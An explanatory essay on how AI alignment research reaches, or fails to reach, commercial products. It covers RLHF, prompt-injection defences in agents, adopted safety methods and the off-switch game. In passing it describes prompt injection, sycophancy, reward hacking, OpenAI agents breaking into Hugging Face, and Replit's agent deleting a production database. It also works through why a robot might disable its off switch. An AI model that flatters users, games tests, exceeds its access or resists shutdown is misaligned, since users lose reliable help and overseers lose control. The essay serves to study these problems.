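# How AI alignment research is lost or changed on the way into commercial products

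## How a research result becomes part of a product

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend. It produces theorems, papers, training methods, tests and monitoring tools. Most people use AI through a product, such as OpenAI's chat assistant ChatGPT, so they benefit from alignment research only as far as the company has built it in. Engineers call the live systems that serve a company's users *production*, as opposed to the prototypes that researchers run for themselves. A published result must pass through several hand-offs to reach production, and at each one somebody can drop, postpone or change it.

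### How companies train a language model

Most of these products use large language models, programs that produce text. In *pre-training*, the model learns grammar, facts and many skills by predicting what comes next in a very large amount of text. At this point it only continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. *Post-training* is the later training that shapes how the model behaves towards users. Developers apply many alignment methods at this stage.

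OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trains its models. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. During reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI also chooses how much each signal counts, which shapes the model's final behaviour.

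Developers often get a training signal from human comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Because the reward model only approximates what people prefer, training can pass its errors on to the language model.

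### Formal and empirical results

A *formal result* is a claim proved from stated assumptions. For instance, a standard theorem of learning theory gives an upper limit on how often a trained program will err on new cases, provided they come from the same source as the training cases. If a company's customers ask about matters unlike anything in the training data, the theorem is still true, but its limit doesn't apply to that company's product.

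Such conditions can be very narrow. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) includes a sample record for a tool that analyses images of brain tissue. One key assumption is that the training and production images come from the exact same sensor. A laboratory that changed its imaging equipment would have to retrain the whole model.

An *empirical result* is an observation about the particular models tested in an experiment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows how little may carry over to other models. The study looked at how a weak model can teach a stronger one, to prepare for when people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the stronger model ended no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it reached its full potential. Two researchers spent seven days refining four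 known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked as autonomous researchers for five more days and reached 0.97.

Both scores came from small, freely available Qwen models. The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks that had not been used to develop it. Anthropic then tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's production training infrastructure, and found no statistically significant improvement, a result nobody could have predicted from the 0.97 score. The Decoder put the gain at 0.5 points. Anthropic cautions that it tried only one idea with a simple scoring method, so the trial does not prove that the approach fails on large models.

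Some results do transfer. In August 2026 Anthropic reported fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), that still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used to develop them. The research models were small, so this is a fairly short step. Better evidence comes from a separate run, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters a great deal because the method has to share a training run with many others.

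### The stages from idea to product

Lavin and colleagues took the scale NASA uses to judge the maturity of spacecraft technology and adapted it to machine learning. Their version runs from level 0, first principles, to level 9, deployment, with a review at each level. They complain that engineers in industry commonly push straight through to deployment. Although the scale is a proposal for how work should proceed, it is still a useful guide to who makes which decisions.

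At level 0, the head of the laboratory or team is the only reviewer of a theorem or idea, and assesses its mathematical validity and its potential novelty or use. Theoretical work often has no data yet, so it can remain unclear for a long time whether its assumptions fit any real product.

The paper is based on small experiments, often on sample or synthetic data. Fellow researchers check its rigour, and journal or conference reviewers decide whether to publish it. Lavin and colleagues accept hacky code at this stage and even discourage full test coverage, because the aim is speed. A company that picks up the paper therefore gets a claim and some evidence, perhaps with code that wasn't written for customers. The paper's conditions can easily be lost when others repeat only its headline figure.

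The next stage is a prototype, which in alignment research is usually built on a small model. The research team chooses between developing it towards an application and continuing with research. Product managers often first see the work at the proof of concept, when the team switches from simulated to real data and measures how much computing the system needs as well as its accuracy. According to Lavin and colleagues, organisations commonly pause projects that have passed the review at this stage until they can spare the resources. New requirements also emerge along the way. For example, the brain-tissue tool began as theory about curved geometries, in which the researchers found a way to arrange unlabelled data by its hidden hierarchy. It became clear only in later reviews that users would need confidence scores, explanations and a human expert in the loop.

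A research result moves into a product when it is included in a large training run or in a serving system, the software that takes in users' requests and returns answers. A safety method can become part of post-training, for example, or a filter in the serving system. Some in the technology industry call this hand-off "the valley of death" because managers struggle to find resources and to fit the new technology into existing plans. Engineers also have to rewrite the code to a higher standard. Lavin and colleagues warn against leaving integration to software engineers alone, since hidden assumptions of the model tend to cause failures at this point.

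A method used in a training run can also lose its effect because of changes elsewhere, without anyone deciding to remove it. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one updated model. In April 2025 it prepared an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

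The finished candidate is then tested before release. At the time, OpenAI used automated tests on stored questions, trials by its own experts, safety evaluations and A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares the results. Its *blocking evaluations*, the tests that stop a release if the model fails them, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (confident invention), but used those tests more to track progress, and it had no deployment test for sycophancy. The choice of which tests can block a release determines how much influence the research behind them has.

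Companies still make that decision largely internally. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari found in November 2026 that much of the testing still took place within the companies. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that month. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

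The company's leaders make the release decision, and they also consider customers and competitors. For the most dangerous capabilities, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigned the review to a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders. The group could recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership could accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversaw those decisions. In the more ordinary case of the sycophantic update, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests and the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

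These rules are changing. In July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for safety checks earlier in the process, with structured safety documentation required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages, which are research, deployment to employees and external deployment, with a safety review before a model advances to the next. By then the company had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for more safety work. By OpenAI's own account, safety research can now affect a model's progress there well before the launch meeting.

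Later updates raise the earlier questions again. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, each with new post-training, so test results from launch day soon described a model that users no longer had. Lavin and colleagues propose sending any changed component back to the integration stage or earlier. Updates also let developers fix problems. OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic version on a Friday and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

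### Four forms of loss

The GPT-4o episode involved three of the four problems that can affect a research result on its way into a product. *Delay* means that a product uses the result late. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance and mirroring when it released the update, but had not yet made that research part of its deployment process. *Weakening* means that a product uses the result in a way that gives a weaker guarantee than it could have. A deception test gives users some protection if it can stop a launch, but much less if the company only records the score. *Distortion* means that a product uses the result in a form that no longer serves the original aim. Developers train models on human feedback to make them more helpful, but thumbs-up ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a model trained on them may learn to please users.

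The remaining form is *non-adoption*, where no product ever uses the result. The forms can overlap, as when a company adopts a test late and then never lets it block a release. They describe what happened to a result but don't settle whether the company was wrong. A well-documented case from outside safety research shows why that question must be considered separately.

### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve the accuracy of Cinematch, its system for predicting how members would rate films, by 10%. Contestants received about 100 million past ratings, on a scale of one to five stars. Amatriain, who worked at Netflix, writes in *Big & Personal* (2013) that the company wanted better recommendations but needed a question that was easier to measure. It chose the root mean squared error of the predicted ratings, which is the square root of the average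 squared error. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* gives the simplest example, in which predicting three stars for a film the viewer gave four produces an error of one. Cinematch's error was about 0.95, and the target was about 0.857.

After a year, the leading team had achieved an 8.43% improvement by combining 107 algorithms, with more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix adopted the two best algorithms. Matrix factorization, which had an error of 0.8914, describes each member and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match. A restricted Boltzmann machine, which had an error of 0.8990, is a small neural network that finds patterns in which films people rate and how they rate them. Averaging the two algorithms' predictions worked better than using either alone because they made different mistakes (Murray, 2016). The blend had an error of 0.88,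 about three quarters of the way to the target.

Even these two methods needed further work. Their inventors had built them for 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion. They also hadn't designed the methods to handle new ratings as members added them. Netflix solved both problems, put the methods into production and was still using them in 2013.

The team that won the $1 million prize in September 2009 had blended hundreds of models to pass the 10% mark. Netflix never deployed the full ensemble. It tested some of the new methods on stored data and concluded that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort (quoted in FlowingData, 2012). Amatriain gives no figures for the accuracy gain or the effort, so outsiders cannot check that judgement, but it is plausible because two methods had already delivered so much of the gain. Netflix could at least measure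 the accuracy it was giving up, whereas OpenAI had no comparable figure for sycophancy in April 2025.

Netflix's other reason was that its goal had changed from predicting star ratings to ranking titles by how likely a member was to play and enjoy them. The business had moved from mailing DVDs to streaming, and the company could now see what members played, browsed and searched for. Star ratings had also proved noisy, and Amatriain suggests that the prize target was close to the best accuracy the noise allowed. A predicted rating was one of many inputs to the new ranking, along with a film's popularity, and the winning ensemble would have improved only that input.

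## Which safety results reach products, and how long they take

Netflix knew which algorithms it had turned down, but outsiders have no such list for alignment research, so they have to estimate from public documents how much of it reaches products. The most direct estimate concerns AI *agents*, language models that can carry out tasks on a computer, such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web and using other companies' software. These abilities make agents vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them as if they had come from the user.

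### What production agents use

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 59 academic papers with 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, as they stood in April 2026. The systems included Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. It sorted defences into five categories and counted the papers, systems and plugins that had at least one mechanism in each category.

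| Category | Papers (of 59) | Production systems (of 21) | Plugins (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Runtime approval | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Policy specification | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labelling | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Scope configuration limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. A user might confine the agent to one project folder and switch off its internet access. With runtime approval, the agent stops before an action and asks a person to allow or reject it. In policy specification, people write rules for the agent as plain sentences in a text file or as statements in a formal language.

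Trust labelling marks data, tools or other agents by how far they can be trusted, and the system carries these labels along as the agent works. Text from an unknown website can then be used in a summary but not to choose an email's recipient. One such design, CaMeL, checks what each tool may do before every call and achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in its evaluation. Another, Fides, blocked every prompt-injection attack in its benchmark tests.

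Intent anchoring compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for, without requiring extra work from the user. Task Shield uses a language model to judge whether each step serves the user's task. Attacks against it succeeded 2.07% of the time. MELON runs the task again with the user's request masked and compares the two runs.

Of the 35 paper entries in Wang and colleagues' table, 13 fall in two categories that no production system used, and the other 22 fall in categories that most production systems used. (A few papers count in two categories.) The table doesn't support the paper's description of the two unused categories as the ones academics study most, because policy specification has as many papers as both combined. Academic research does differ from what production systems use, but by less than the abstract suggests.

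Policy specification also varies in a way the table doesn't show. More than half of the academic designs give the rules to a separate program, which enforces them without consulting the language model. Some products do this too, including Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. However, five of the 14 production systems' policy layers put the rules in the model's instructions and rely on the model to obey them, so a successful prompt injection can override the rules. This is weakening in the sense introduced earlier, because the product has written policies but lacks the guarantee that made them attractive in the research. Part of the reason is that ordinary users can't write formal rules. Automatic rule-writing doesn't yet solve this. In one system, AgentSpec, it produced only about 71% of the rules needed.

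The counts depend on how the researchers coded the systems. Two of them independently coded a random 20% of the papers and systems and reconciled their categories. One then coded the remaining 80%, with spot checks by the other. They report no measure of how often they agreed, so the differences between 14, 15 and 16 systems shouldn't carry much weight. A few coding mistakes are less likely to explain the two counts of zero out of 21 systems.

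The zeros depend more on the definitions. Wang and colleagues counted a mechanism only if a person took part in the security decision, either explicitly or by stating the task. Salesforce, for example, labels data inside its Einstein Trust Layer, but they left it out because users never see the labels. The zero for trust labelling therefore means that no system let users see or set the labels. Intent anchoring is even harder to count because it runs in the background by design, and the researchers worked from official documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports. They would have missed a company that compared its agent's actions with users' requests but never wrote about it.

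### What companies disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of a public database of agent products, has 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the fields concern safety and evaluation, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. The share of empty entries was 66% for agents sold to businesses, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat products.

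Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one.

Even companies that publish a lot about safety often describe the underlying model rather than the agent built on it. Among the agents in the AI Agent Index, only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a *system card*, a safety report published with a product, that covered the agent itself. According to the index's *Further Details* page, thirteen agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and only these four disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent. Testing the model alone can miss problems that appear once it has tools, permissions and access to a user's accounts.

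A company with no public safety results may still have done safety work. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they could find nothing public and "None" only where they had confirmed that something was absent. They also gave the 30 companies four weeks to correct their Index entries, but only four sent substantive comments. Perplexity, for example, has published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet, its browser agent. In 2025 security researchers found several ways to attack Comet by prompt injection. Outsiders can't tell from the public record how much the company's own research protected Comet's users.

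The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about capabilities and little about safety. The two editions used different selection rules, so their figures can't show whether disclosure improved.

A count from public documents therefore gives a minimum for the number of products that use a safety method. It is much less useful for judging how well the method works, since a company can document a feature that is weak or that most users switch off. It also doesn't show whether a company tested and rejected a method or never tried it.

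### What company researchers publish

Another way to estimate the gap is to measure how much of the research concerns products in use. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research and to sort those by topic.

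The companies' safety papers were mostly about aligning models and testing them, usually before release. Only about 4% of all the companies' generative-AI papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with areas where deployed systems can do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. When each paper was divided among its authors' institutions, the companies accounted for nine papers on medical uses, eight on misinformation and six on behavioural problems such as sycophancy. None of the behavioural papers, from companies or universities, covered addiction or the relationships that people form with chatbots.

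Products also use safety measures that researchers rarely write about. Companies commonly filter what users send and what models return, but Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in the collection. Companies have the records needed to study these measures but have reasons to keep them private, because detailed logs could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation and lead to lawsuits.

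These shares are approximate. The study found the high-risk papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so it would miss a paper on emotional dependence that used none of them. It excluded system cards, where companies report some of their work on deployed models. It also omitted OpenAI's main paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations and described one of the most important transfers from alignment research into a product.

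Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the institutions they studied published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons. If companies publish less of the research they use, comparisons between papers and products will miss more of the successful transfers.

### Five methods that reached products

Some alignment methods have a documented route into products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took the longest of the five described here. In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people compared short video clips of simulated robots and game-playing programs. The method left out parts of earlier theory about how machines could learn human goals. In January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*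 that models trained with human feedback had become the default in its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.

That is a delay of more than four and a half years, but for most of it OpenAI had no commercial language model that could use the method. The API opened in June 2020, and the new models had been in testing on it for more than a year when they became the default.

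*Constitutional AI* reduces the human judgement that RLHF needs. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published it in December 2022. Developers write a short list of principles, and the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers. Its choices replace human comparisons about harm in training the reward model, while people still supply the comparisons about helpfulness.

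Anthropic launched its assistant Claude in March 2023 and described the principles behind it that May in *Claude's Constitution*. The method of training on these principles was easy to adopt because it kept the main steps of RLHF but no longer required people to read and compare large numbers of harmful answers, which was expensive and unpleasant. The company could also change the principles without collecting all the comparisons again.

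The instruction hierarchy is a ranking of whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares language models to an operating system that runs every command with full privileges, whoever sent it. The paper proposes training the model to defer to the more privileged source. A company that builds a customer-service assistant would rank above the assistant's users, and both would rank above text the assistant finds on a web page. The researchers created synthetic examples of conflicting instructions and trained GPT-3.5 on them with ordinary post-training methods.

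OpenAI published its instruction hierarchy paper in April 2024. Three months later it released GPT-4o mini, which it described as the first model in its API to use the method. OpenAI had a clear commercial reason to move quickly, since its business customers needed the model to follow their instructions even when users tried to override them. But the model learns only a tendency to respect the ranking of instructions, whereas an operating system enforces privileges in code. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still describes prompt injection as a documented weakness of nearly every kind of deployment. It also finds no published training method with more than three or four levels of privilege.

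In December 2024, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described *deliberative alignment*, a training method for models that write a chain of thought before they answer. They gave a model a request along with the relevant part of the company's safety policy, collected its reasoning and answer, and used a second model to select the examples that followed the policy well. They then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on these examples, so that it would learn to recall the policy itself. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with scores from a judge model that had access to the policy.

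OpenAI's *o1 System Card* had named the method earlier that month, so the product came out slightly before the paper. The training didn't require people to write model answers, and it built on the reasoning that OpenAI was already developing to improve performance. The researchers also reported that the method made models harder to trick into harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Safety training often improves one of these and worsens the other.

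*Inoculation prompting*, the newest of the five methods, tries to stop a model from learning a bad behaviour by asking for that behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied it to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. Their training examples included code that passed the supplied tests but failed on other inputs. They changed the training prompts to request such code, then left the request out when they used the model. The method probably works because the request already accounts for the bad code, so training does less to change how the model behaves without the request.

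Inoculation prompting reduced the unwanted behaviour in four settings without a substantial loss of the skills the researchers wanted to teach. Tan and colleagues released a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), that same month, October. In November, Anthropic wrote in *From shortcuts to sabotage* that it was using the technique to train Claude. Adoption was easy because a developer only has to reword some training prompts.

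A later paper, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), reports a problem in GPT-4.1 models that had been trained on insecure code with an instruction to act as a malicious assistant. The instruction reduced misbehaviour in the standard tests, but the models still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). These were research models deliberately trained on harmful data, so the result doesn't establish that Claude has the same weakness. But it shows that a model trained this way can pass the usual tests and still behave badly in some contexts.

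| Method | First paper | First documented product use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017, Christiano and colleagues | January 2022, default in OpenAI's API, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* | 4 years 7 months |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022, Bai and colleagues | March 2023, launch of Claude; method described in *Claude's Constitution*, May 2023 | 3 months |
| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024, *The Instruction Hierarchy* | July 2024, GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's launch announcement | 3 months |
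| Deliberative alignment | December 2024, Guan and colleagues | December 2024, o1, *o1 System Card* | None |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025, Wichers and colleagues | November 2025, training of Claude, *From shortcuts to sabotage* | 1 month |

The table doesn't give a typical delay for alignment research, because all five methods in it reached products and it leaves out those still waiting. Companies also decide when to publish, so the delay inside a company is unknown. OpenAI, for example, may have worked on deliberative alignment for a long time before either date in the table.

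Still, the company that first used each of the last four methods had its own researchers working on it. Each method also fits into post-training, which the company was already doing, and needs no new component in the serving system. This avoids much of the difficulty of transferring a result between organisations and rebuilding it for production. The academic defences in Wang and colleagues' survey, by contrast, usually require an agent's developer to add a new program, label its data or pay for another model to check each step.

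### Usefulness to the product

All five methods also made the products better for customers or cheaper to build. Human raters preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Constitutional AI reduced the need for human labelling, the instruction hierarchy gave business customers more control, and deliberative alignment reduced needless refusals. Inoculation prompting addressed a fault that programmers would notice, since code that only passes the tests is of little use to them. This suggests that companies readily adopt safety methods that also improve the product.

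Some alignment researchers now apply a similar standard well before a method could reach a product. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Anthropic's August 2026 study of ten kinds of misbehaviour, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) disqualified any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, however much it improved safety. In the trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they also rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests.

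The rule affected human researchers' ideas as well as those of the AI systems. Twenty-eight people submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. At least one human idea both passed the capability check and improved the safety score on only four of those seven. The rule makes sense for a company that wants methods it can use, but it gives no credit to a method that gives up some capability for a lot of safety, which might still be worth having in a high-risk product.

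Usefulness also makes it harder to say what counts as a safety result. Ren and colleagues' 2024 paper *Safetywashing* takes its title from a term for presenting general improvements in capability as progress on safety. They combined each model's scores on ordinary capability tests into a single measure and found that scores on many safety tests rose with it. A company could therefore improve its scores on these safety tests simply by building a more capable model. The models in that study are now old, and a correlation between two scores doesn't prove that a given method adds nothing to safety. But if people identify successful transfers by looking for improved safety scores, some of their examples may actually be capability research.

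Usefulness to customers is a less obvious explanation for the safety methods in production agents. Fifteen of the 21 systems had runtime approval, even though it interrupts people while they work and a single task in Claude Code can trigger dozens of requests. Runtime approval can prevent expensive accidents, so it counts as useful if the word covers protection as well as convenience. But under that definition, almost any safety method that a company adopts can be called useful after the fact, which makes the explanation difficult to disprove.

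Companies can also leave a useful method unused. The research system RTBAS asks for approval only when an action looks risky. It stopped every targeted attack in its tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. Wang and colleagues write that no production system has adopted this approach, although their appendix lists Cursor among the systems that ask for approval only when the estimated risk is high enough. Codex does something similar by automatically approving actions inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment where mistakes can do less damage. Parts of the idea may therefore have reached products without the published method.

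A safety method probably has an easier time reaching products if it also improves them, and the five cases are consistent with that. They can't show how much this matters, because the four methods that reached products quickly also came from inside the companies and needed little new engineering. A better test would use methods chosen before anyone knew which would succeed, including some from universities and some that made products less convenient.

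### Non-adoption as a filter

Wang and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation of why production agents don't use some methods. They believe the developers of 21 production systems independently learned from experience that asking people what they want is more reliable than having a model infer it. They deny that companies are lazy or technically conservative. On this account, when developers don't adopt a method, that is evidence that it isn't good enough.

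Three of their arguments concern the limits of automatic judgement. Users often give vague instructions, such as "fix this bug", which provide little to check an action against. Some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows, and a more capable model would still lack them. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that checks it. By contrast, a rule that lets an agent read only one folder doesn't depend on any model's interpretation. One system that tried to predict users' approval decisions was right 85.1% of the time.

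These are good reasons to be cautious about leaving decisions to a model alone. They count against intent anchoring more than trust labelling, which is also meant to let people express their wishes directly. A model could still block obvious attacks and leave unclear cases to the user, and Wang and colleagues recommend combining automatic checks with human decisions.

The adoption figures are weaker evidence than the arguments. The 21 systems may not be independent, because developers can copy features from competitors and many build on the same models. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents in their Index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Wide adoption also doesn't show that a mechanism works well. Wang and colleagues call the current forms of human participation "broken", because people who face too many requests stop reading them. Scope configuration, the most widely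 adopted defence in the survey, failed in July 2025 when Replit's sandbox gave its agent access to live data and the agent deleted a production database.

The researchers also don't know why companies haven't adopted the other two categories. Trust labelling can demand a lot of work from users, but companies haven't adopted the versions that need little work either, and intent anchoring needs none. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers may not value a safeguard they never see, and that people find it hard to understand why an agent has refused something they just asked for. They acknowledge that nobody in the literature they surveyed has tested either idea. The first would be a marketing problem and wouldn't show whether the method is sound.

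Some of the methods also had very little time to reach products. The first of the five papers on intent anchoring appeared in December 2024, and the latest appeared a month before the survey's April 2026 cutoff. The trust-labelling papers go back only to September 2024. RLHF had no documented product use two years after its first paper, so it would have scored zero in a similar survey in 2019.

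## From theories of learning human goals to preference training

RLHF is one of the clearest cases of an alignment method reaching products, but it covers only a small part of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a broader theory about how machines could learn what people want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote that their method could be seen as a specific instance of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. This restriction and several later ones made the idea practical, but they also removed the features that gave a machine a reason to accept correction.

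### A game in which only the person knows the goal

Researchers describe a machine's goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person act and works out which reward function would explain the behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using this method to align machines with people. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee every morning could wrongly end up wanting coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare supplies are or what to do when something goes wrong.

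"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" instead describes a game with two players, a human and a robot. A parameter θ specifies what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At every step, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aH, aR; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action aH, the robot's action aR and θ. Because the robot's reward is always the human's actual reward, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it, without anyone having to program either aim separately.

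In one of the paper's examples, a human wants paperclips, each worth θ to her, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she values staples slightly more. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would follow her preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot learns that she values them almost equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is therefore her best choice, because what the robot learns from it raises the total from 46.92 to 51.

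After the human's turn, the robot in this example gets no more information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that its best policy is then to act as though θ equaled the average of its remaining estimates, so it loses nothing by discarding its uncertainty at that point. Before then, the uncertainty affects whether it should act, ask or wait.

These games are hard to solve. The 2016 paper simplified the mathematics considerably, but its main experiment still used a simulated robot on a grid, with rewards that depended on three or ten features. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the number of actions to consider still grew exponentially with the number of possible goals. They removed that exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally. This let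 them solve larger games, though still far smaller ones than a commercial assistant would face.

### Why a robot would leave its off switch alone

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the ideas of CIRL to this problem. In the game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

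Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the human can always tell a good action from a bad one, she allows the good action and switches the robot off before the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Because the robot aims to do what is best for her, it gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

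Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly at rate e, the robot gets 10 with probability 0.6(1 − e) and −10 with probability 0.4e, so waiting is worth 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this falls to 2, the same as acting at once. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by acting without waiting for her.

A robot that is certain the action is worth 2, the average of the uncertain robot's estimates, gains nothing by waiting for a perfect judge, because the judge would always let it go ahead. If the judge sometimes errs, with probability e, waiting is worth only 2(1 − e), so the robot has a reason to disable the switch.

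| Judge's error rate | Acting at once | Waiting, if the robot is uncertain | Waiting, if the robot is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both robots expect the same value from acting, so the difference comes entirely from uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This requires the human's choice to depend on the action's value. A lightning strike could also shut the robot down, but the robot would learn nothing from it about what the human wants.

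The result comes with several caveats. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what to do and the child is a poor judge. A robot with too little confidence in its estimates is also ineffective. In the researchers' simulations, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified reduced its value to the human, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

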